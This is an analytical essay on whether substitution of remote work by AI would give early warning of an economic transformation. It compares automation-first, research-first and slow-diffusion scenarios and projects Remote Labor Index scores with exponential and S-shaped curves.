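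Growth lasts if automation keeps moving to new tasks, as it has for a long time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have occurred. The task shares are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a heroic way to measure them.

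If the shares are roughly right, people gave up about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year for more than seventy years, and growth stayed fairly stable. So substitution at that pace is a sign of business as usual, and it would have to be much faster to signal a transformation. If AI took over the third of people's tasks that can be done remotely in ten years, the pace would be about 4 percent a year, close to what Jones and Tonetti find for the computer industry.

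In their simulations, growth at the historical pace of automation reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation assumes that machines keep improving at the computer industry's rate in all work, including work that requires robots, so a decade of rapid office automation followed by a pause would not produce the same result.

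At the historical pace, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether AI eventually automates every task or 3 percent of tasks always need a person. Growth figures would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the last bottlenecks will disappear.

Whether growth counts as transformative also depends on how it is measured. GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so all of its growth comes from adding machines and AI workers. If statisticians counted AI chips as capital, they would attribute much of such a boom to investment. An economy growing by 20 percent a year could then fail to meet a definition of transformation based on productivity growth, like the one in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*.

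### Why cheap AI work can shrink in the statistics

GDP counts work at the price people pay for it. If AI makes a kind of work a hundred times cheaper and customers buy ten times as much, they spend 90 percent less on it while getting far more. Agriculture followed this pattern. It once made up most of the output of many economies and is now 1 to 2 percent of US GDP, because people did not want many times more food as it became cheaper. In Britain during the industrial revolution, by contrast, cheaper cloth attracted so many new buyers that textiles became a larger part of the economy.

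The two-input model reproduces both outcomes. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold expansion of remote work reduces its share of income from 40 percent to 0.7 percent, while total output rises by two-thirds. At an elasticity of 2, the same expansion raises the share to 87 percent. Remote work's share could therefore shrink even if AI did the work successfully, because income would shift to the work AI could not do.

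Real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes, should still record the extra output, but only if statisticians notice that the price has fallen. Suppose companies used to pay translators $100,000 for 1,000 documents and now pay $5,000 for AI to translate 5,000. Output has risen fivefold, but if the price index still follows what human translators charge, official figures will show a 95 percent fall. If a company's own staff translate the documents with an AI subscription they already have, there is no purchase from the translation industry to count.

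Prices of AI work are falling fast enough for this to matter. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, customers would have to use 13 times as much AI each year to keep their spending on a given level of performance constant. Total investment in AI has still risen, because customers keep moving to better models and using them more. Separately, Epoch AI found that US GDP figures omit most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the country. This has lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

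Anyone tracking substitution can learn about the elasticity from falling prices instead of assuming it. For each kind of remote work, they would add what customers pay people to what customers pay for AI, and compare the total with the price of a finished piece of work. If total spending rises as the price falls, demand is responding as it did for textiles. If spending falls with the price, as it did for food, even complete automation of that work would add little to growth. Freelance platforms such as Upwork publish only payments to people, so their figures would have to be combined with AI companies' revenue from the same kinds of work.

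## Judging whether the signal would come early enough

A fall in paid remote work is a useful warning only if it begins long enough before the transformation for people to notice it and respond. In payroll data, a gap that grows by 4 points a year takes nearly two years to become clear. If a government then needed three years to set up income support for displaced workers, substitution would have to begin at least five years before the transformation.

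Whether AI would start replacing remote workers early enough to serve as a warning depends on what it automates first. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to replace ordinary workers for years before growth takes off. The scenario *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will automate their own research before most employers have changed much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, in which case a growth explosion might never come.

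### Broad automation first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett start by arguing that formal research contributes little to growth. Private research added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that public research added about as much again. Output per hour grew by 1.9 percent a year, so research explains about a fifth of that growth. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so AI companies can earn far more by automating ordinary jobs.

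Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and only one of those six is among the five most important. An AI system that could do the other tasks, such as using equipment and coordinating long projects with colleagues, could already do most other jobs. They therefore expect automation to be "diffuse and salient", displacing workers in many industries before growth accelerates. If they are right, remote-work substitution would give years of warning, perhaps decades.

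In April 2025, Erdil estimated a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30 percent chance that it happens within ten. One of his methods was to extrapolate the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia until it matched the $20 trillion a year that remote jobs pay worldwide. At a constant growth rate, that would take seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

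Early in 2026, revenue growth was accelerating instead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. A rate based on a few months may not last, but so far this evidence favors a date earlier than Erdil's median.

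The weakness in Erdil and Barnett's argument is that the most valuable use of AI need not come first. An AI company can automate its own research without finding customers for it. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, because people do AI research almost entirely at a computer.

Their better argument is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If the figure were the same for researchers and experiments, and the two had equal weight, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress only about fivefold. Nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for AI research. Erdil gave a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months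 while computing power no more than doubled.

### AI research first

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff that lasts about a year. During 2027, AI goes from doing all of a leading company's coding to being superintelligent, or far better than the best human experts. Most other employers would barely have begun to adapt by then.

The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, they put the pace at about 75 percent, which would put the takeoff between mid-2027 and late 2028, counting from the scenario's publication.

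*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives earlier forecasts for a related milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents' time horizons were doubling about every four months. A similar but simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted in February that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032.

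By August, the group preferred to forecast from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a worker. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates from how fast the gain above 1 doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and that gain doubled every six months, engineers would be three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. The forecast therefore depends on measuring uplift accurately, which has proved difficult.

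METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. A second trial began that August with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the trial's results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study probably missed the people who gained most. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they did not want to do without AI (METR, 2026).

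Asking workers avoids this problem but relies on their own judgment. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts that the gain was so large. The survey asked about value because speedups can overstate AI's benefit. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one.

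In its November 2026 pilot, METR randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 instead of relying on self-reports. Those with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was already helping, the total gain over working without AI was larger, but the pilot covered only one task, which was unusually easy to check.

Measures of code output suggest a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024, and Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, it still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But METR found in March that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written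 changes that passed a widely used coding test.

### How fast one company is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the pace of a whole company instead of individual workers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tracked an index that combines scores from many tests, most of which have clear right answers. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

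Other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

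In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the assessment to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The revision is large, given that it rests mainly on one company's test scores.

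AI still does poorly at the parts of research that need judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new AI evaluations for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, although the model was well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check.

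METR's assessment still counts against Erdil's prediction that algorithms would not improve much faster until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR's estimates are right, Anthropic's progress became nearly twice as fast while payroll records showed no comparable effect of AI on experienced workers. But an acceleration of 1.9 times is far below the tenfold one that Erdil thought unlikely, so he could still be right to doubt that software alone can drive a takeoff.

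### Models that the market cannot see

Data from freelance platforms and payrolls can show only the effects of AI that clients and employers can use. METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on November 9, so the company had it for at least 47 days before the public knew what it could do. The gap may now be larger. Axios reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Models that are never sold could speed up research without replacing any workers outside these companies.

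Suppose an AI company releases a model seven weeks after finishing it, and employers immediately start replacing staff so fast that the payroll gap grows by 10 points a year. Analysts would need eight or nine months to be sure of the gap and another six weeks to publish the result. Almost a year would pass between the company finishing the model and analysts publishing, about as long as the entire takeoff in *AI 2027*.

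Software jobs might give an earlier warning, since AI companies sell the same kind of coding agents they use themselves. Lifland and colleagues added AI revenue to their forecasting methods in August, so even forecasters who expect research to be automated first see some value in market data. But a fall in programming jobs alone would not show whether AI could choose good experiments, which matters more for automating research.

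### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the economy greatly but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and adoption, which can go only as fast as organizations, laws and habits change. They expect people to spend more of their work directing and supervising AI as it takes over tasks.

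Such delays have good historical precedent. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3 percent of US homes had electric lighting twenty years later, according to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). By the early 1920s, factories had electrified only half of their capacity. Steam-powered factories had to cluster their machines around heavy driveshafts, and owners gained most from electricity once they had rearranged the machines along a production line. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity grows slowly while firms invest in reorganizing and faster afterward.

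The decline of farm work took even longer. More than 40 percent of US workers farmed in 1880 and about 3 percent in 1970, a fall of about 4 percentage points per decade. People can now do 37 percent of jobs from home, so at the same pace AI would need more than 90 years to replace those jobs.

Office work has already gone through one large substitution without transforming the economy. Deming and colleagues found that secretaries, billing clerks and similar workers have fallen by more than half as a share of US jobs since 1990. As a signal of explosive growth, this decline would have been a false alarm for over thirty years. The early spread of computers did not bring faster growth either. Fortune's *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026) recounts that US productivity growth fell from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent afterward,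 a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987.

AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, partly because firms can use it on computers they already own. Most French firms with at least 20 employees use generative AI, though few have seen productivity gains. Electrification is therefore a better guide to how long reorganization takes than to how soon firms start using AI. It would be a poor guide to the agents Aschenbrenner predicted, which could join a company like a new employee, because firms would have less to reorganize.

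If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, substitution will give plenty of warning, but its size alone will not show whether a transformation is coming. The speed of substitution would be more informative.

### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

National accounts might also provide a warning. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) proposed six tests for whether computing was about to push growth above 20 percent a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues three of them and adds other measures. The table compares Nordhaus's results with Stanford's readings for July 2026.

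| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labor | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
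| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

In Nordhaus's simulation, the share of income that goes to capital rises as machines replace workers, and growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time the share passes 80 percent. The share could therefore serve as a warning. At the rate it was rising when he wrote, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2100. The same kind of projection for the share of capital that consists of computers and software gave a date more than a century away.

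These projections assume that past trends continue, so they would miss a sudden acceleration. Stanford's "strong evidence" for capital's share also calls for caution, because the test is whether a measure is unusually high compared with its 2010 level. A steady rise that began long before ChatGPT therefore counts as evidence. The Stanford lab rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

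Productivity is a particularly late signal. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off (Fortune, 2026). Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

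Official figures are also noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives only 2.1 percent for the whole year. Even Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7 percent is below the average for 1948 to 1973, so growth would have to rise much further before anyone could tell a transformation from a good decade.

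Remote-work substitution should appear well before capital's share reaches Nordhaus's threshold of 80 percent. Wages from remote jobs equal about 28 percent of US GDP. If AI replaced all these workers, all their pay went to the owners of capital and none of them found another job, capital's share would rise from about 40 percent to 68 percent. More than a third of jobs would have disappeared by then, and the losses would have shown up in payroll data years earlier unless the change was very fast.

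Interest rates are the one measure in Stanford's set that might move before substitution occurs. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates as soon as they expected explosive growth. Stanford finds mild evidence of this, but rates also rise for many other reasons, such as government borrowing.

### What would tell the three orders apart

| What to observe | Broad automation first | AI research first | Slow diffusion |
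|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves with the same computing power | Speeds up only after AI has replaced many workers | Speeds up several-fold before most employers change | May speed up, with little effect on employers |
| Paid remote work by experienced staff | Falls for years across many industries | Changes little outside software until late | Falls gradually over decades |

The best way to test Erdil and Barnett's order of events against that of *AI 2027* is to see whether the pace of AI research or the employment of experienced remote workers changes first. Erdil's tenfold acceleration would be a clear test if it appeared at several AI companies while their computing power stayed about the same. METR's estimate for Anthropic is weak evidence that research is speeding up first, but the figure of 1.4, with other companies' models included, is too small to be conclusive. Repeating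 the assessment at other companies, with fewer redactions, would give much better evidence.

A faster pace of research would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the delay to come afterward. We could test their view by measuring how long employers take to replace people once agents can do the work. Suppose agents pass employers' own trials in bookkeeping in 2027, at a tenth of the usual cost. If paid hours of bookkeeping fall by half by 2030, adoption is much faster than electrification was. If they fall by about 2 percent a year, as farming's share of US jobs did, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bookkeeping at least. The measurement should start when agents pass the trials, because a delay before then would only show the agents were not yet good enough.

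## Projecting the trend and weighing the readings together

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 percent on October 29, 2025 to 41.3 percent on November 9, 2026. Extending this trend gives a rough date for when agents might complete nearly all of the index's projects. The simplest curve passes 100 percent, an impossible score, in March 2027, while a more sensible one reaches 90 percent in late August 2027. The August date could easily be wrong by several months, and it implies little about employment.

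### Two curves through the same scores

The simplest projection assumes that the score keeps multiplying at a constant rate. It rose 16.5-fold in 376 days, which is a little over four doublings, or one about every 93 days:

score = 2.5% × 2^(t/93)

Here t is the number of days since October 29, 2025. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the score has doubled about every three months but may not continue to do so, because it has an upper limit.

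An S-shaped curve respects the limit by following the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 2.5 percent means odds of 1 to 39, and 41.3 percent means odds of about 7 to 10. If the odds multiply at a constant rate, their logarithm rises in a straight line:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −3.66 + 0.0088t

The odds then double every 79 days. At low scores this curve looks much like the exponential, but it flattens near the top, so moving from 90 to 95 percent takes as long as moving from 5 to 10 percent.

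| Date | Best score | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Mid-February 2026 | About 4% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| June 9, 2026 (Fable 5) | 15.8% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| September 1, 2026 (Fable 5.1) | 17.9% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| November 9, 2026 (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| December 31, 2026 | | 61% | 53% |
| March 8, 2027 | | 100% | 67% |
| August 25, 2027 | | Over 350% | 90% |

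The table uses the Fable models' release dates, which are June 9 for Fable 5 (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*) and September 1 for Fable 5.1 (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*). The first and last scores define both curves, so only the three scores in between test the fit. The S-curve comes very close to Fable 5's score, but this depends on the date used. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported the score on July 6. At that date, the S-curve gives 18.8 percent and the exponential gives 16.1 percent, so the exponential fits better.

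Both curves overshoot Fable 5.1's score by more than its margin of error, which is about 5 points. Scores jump when companies release new models, and a smooth curve hides this. At the start of November, both curves were at about 39 percent, while Opus 5.5, the best of the earlier models in Anthropic's comparison, scored 21.3 percent.

An S-curve drawn through Fable 5.1's score instead of Fable 5.2's would have predicted 26 percent for November 9 and 90 percent in mid-February 2028. A single new model brought the projected 90 percent date forward by almost six months. Sampling error also affects the projection, although the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval. Varying Fable 5.2's score across its range of 35 to 47.5 percent moves the 90 percent date between early July and late October 2027.

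### If some projects are out of reach

Both curves assume that an agent could eventually pass every project. The real ceiling may be lower, because judges compare agents with the professional who did the original job, and a second professional might not match that work every time. If the ceiling is 80 percent, the straight line applies to ln(p/(0.8 − p)), and the curve reaches 75 percent by August 25, 2027. With a ceiling of 60 percent, it would reach 59 percent by then.

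The scores so far are too low to show whether such a ceiling exists, because the curves with and without one differ clearly only at higher scores. The curve with an 80 percent ceiling gives 16.4 percent for Fable 5 and 28.8 percent for Fable 5.1, each about a percentage point from the curve without a ceiling.

Older benchmarks offer precedents for both outcomes. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, some forecasters expected a quick finish because scores had reached the steep part of the S-curve. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88 percent, but the best model reached 80.9 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Even the share of problems that at least one model had ever solved in Epoch AI's own runs was 87 percent.

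FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, better matches the index's record so far. Its best score rose from 2 percent in mid-December 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later. A straight line in log-odds through those two scores would have reached 94 percent in early November 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached that score by September. However, a computer can check FrontierMath answers, which makes it easy to train models on similar problems, whereas a person still has to judge a bathroom design.

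### Faults that no curve repairs

The Center for AI Safety changed the scaffold, the budgets and the checking of work in July 2026, so the early and late scores come from different tests. If the new setup alone doubled the odds of success, the underlying trend is slower and the S-curve reaches 90 percent in November 2027 instead of August.

Fitting only Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which both came after the change, avoids the problem and gives the end of August 2027, almost the same date as before. But this estimate rests on two scores, and Anthropic's table does not describe the setup for the second or identify who judged the work. The choice of judge matters because the automatic judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in July passed more than twice as many projects as human judges did.

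AI companies may also train their models specifically to do well on the test. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT. Keeping most of the projects private prevents a model from memorizing them, but a company could buy thousands of similar projects from freelancers and train on those. Companies have more reason to do this now that the index appears in product announcements. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified.

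Anthropic's results on other tests help to show how general the improvement was.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects, share of rubric) | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 44.8% | 73.4% |

Fable 5.2 improved far more on the index's freelance projects than on the office projects in AA-Briefcase. Training on work similar to the index's projects could explain this. A general improvement in handling images could also explain it, since much of the index consists of video, 3D models and design, and the model also became much better at reading charts. Testing both Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 on new projects from categories the index left out would help separate these explanations. If Fable 5.2's lead were much smaller on those projects, training on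 similar work would become the more likely explanation.

Even a genuine score of 100 percent would mean only that agents had completed the sampled projects, which exclude work with clients and in teams. If half of all remote working hours resemble the index's projects and agents can do none of the rest, a score of 90 percent would correspond to 45 percent of remote work. Nobody knows what share of remote hours actually resembles the projects, and fitting a better curve to the scores would not reveal it.

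### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with results and found that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI researchers did better, but in late 2024 their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd credits AI with solving such a problem in September 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

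Todd's own forecasts were also too low, and one of his explanations applies to the Remote Labor Index. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. Someone who saw the index move from 2.5 to about 4 percent in its first few months might have expected another point or two by summer.

Some forecasts have become outdated within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, opened on April 20, 2026, that asked what time horizon AI would reach on software tasks at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours, but according to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

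Epoch AI analyzed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people who follow AI closely, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median predictions were close on several benchmarks but far off on AI companies' revenue and on public concern about AI. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares the job cuts that surveyed employers expected in 2025 with those reported a year later.

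| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| Respondents whose organizations cut staff because of AI | 32% | 14% |

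Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, also expected far too little revenue, at about $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. But Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour 50 percent time horizon on software tasks by December 2026 already looked clearly too low by early March, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026*.

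Few people have published forecasts of the Remote Labor Index itself. On the play-money prediction site Manifold, 20 traders have bet on *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, which covers scores up to the end of 2026. Their median forecast was about 30 percent, with a one-third chance of 40 percent or more, so a score of 41.3 percent would be high but not very surprising. A score counts only if the index's creators officially release it and the AI costs no more than a person would.

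A smaller market, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, gives 2027 a 65 percent probability. The S-curve reaches 80 percent in late May of that year, but the market adds little support because it has only seven traders.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its effect on jobs. Employers expected more than twice as many staff cuts as they made, and 39 percent of McKinsey's 2026 respondents again expect cuts in the coming year. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that overall US employment will be up 1 percent in 2027, down 0.5 percent in 2030 and down 4 percent in 2035.

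Skill at predicting benchmarks also doesn't settle the larger dispute about timing. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in the 2025 survey as people who expected it later. Two people can agree that agents will pass 80 percent of freelance projects in 2027 and still disagree by decades about when the economy will change.

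### From a reading to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a single reading should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(reading if a fast transformation is coming) ÷ P(reading if it is not)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability of a fast transformation, or odds of 1 to 4. The index then jumps, and the analyst thinks such a jump is twice as likely if a fast transformation is coming as if one is not. The odds double to 2 to 4, which is a probability of about 33 percent.

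Now suppose scores on three more tests jump in the same month, and each jump is also twice as likely if a fast transformation is coming. These jumps are not independent evidence, because one better model can raise all four scores at once. Epoch AI finds that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with scores on coding and cybersecurity tests, even though the tasks look very different. After the first jump, the others were likely to follow whether or not a transformation was coming. If they add nothing, the probability stays at 33 percent. If each of the three raises the odds by a further fifth, it becomes 46 percent. Treating all four jumps as independent would wrongly multiply the starting odds by 16, to 4 to 1, and give 80 percent.

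Labor-market readings can move together for reasons other than AI. Besides over-hiring and remote work, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* names tariff exposure and reliance on immigrant workers as ways AI-exposed occupations may differ from others. Any of these could reduce both freelance contracts and junior hiring. The main Upwork and ADP studies also both sort workers by AI-exposure ratings from 2023, so an error in those ratings could distort both studies.

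A reading can also lower the probability. If stable employment among experienced workers is 0.7 times as likely with a fast transformation as without one, the analyst's probability falls from 33 percent to 26 percent. But someone who expects AI companies to automate their own research first would expect stable employment until late in the process, so this reading should hardly change their estimate.

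These ratios are judgments, and people who accept the same data can choose very different ones. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict for AI progress and society if certain hypothetical results occurred. Writing down the ratios before the results arrive makes it harder to adjust them afterward to fit a favorite conclusion.

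### Patterns across the readings

Since test scores tend to rise together, an analyst learns more by comparing them with freelance demand and payrolls.

| Test scores | Demand for exposed freelance work | Employment in exposed jobs | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Flat | Flat | Adoption is slow, the tests flatter AI, or AI companies are using their best models mainly for their own research |
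| High | Falling | Stable | AI is replacing small, separable projects; office jobs may follow later or not at all |
| Flat | Falling | Falling | A weak economy or another shared cause is more likely than new AI abilities |
| High | Rising | Falling | Employers may be moving work to freelancers |
| High | Falling | Falling, including experienced staff | Broad substitution is under way; output will show whether growth is following |

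The second row is closest to the 2026 readings, although employment of the youngest workers in exposed jobs has already fallen. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market in July (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

Research from Denmark makes the youth figures harder to interpret. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern there, but that changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, firms that encouraged its use should probably have changed more.

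The dates of the readings also need to match. The main study of Upwork contracts ends in March 2026, when the best published score on the index was about 4 percent. The ADP payroll data end in June, the month Anthropic released Fable 5, so neither dataset could reflect a model that scores 41.3 percent. If employers began replacing staff with Fable 5.2 as soon as it came out, and the payroll gap grew by 10 points a year, the change would become clear in July or August 2027. On the S-curve, agents would be completing almost 90 percent of the projects by then.
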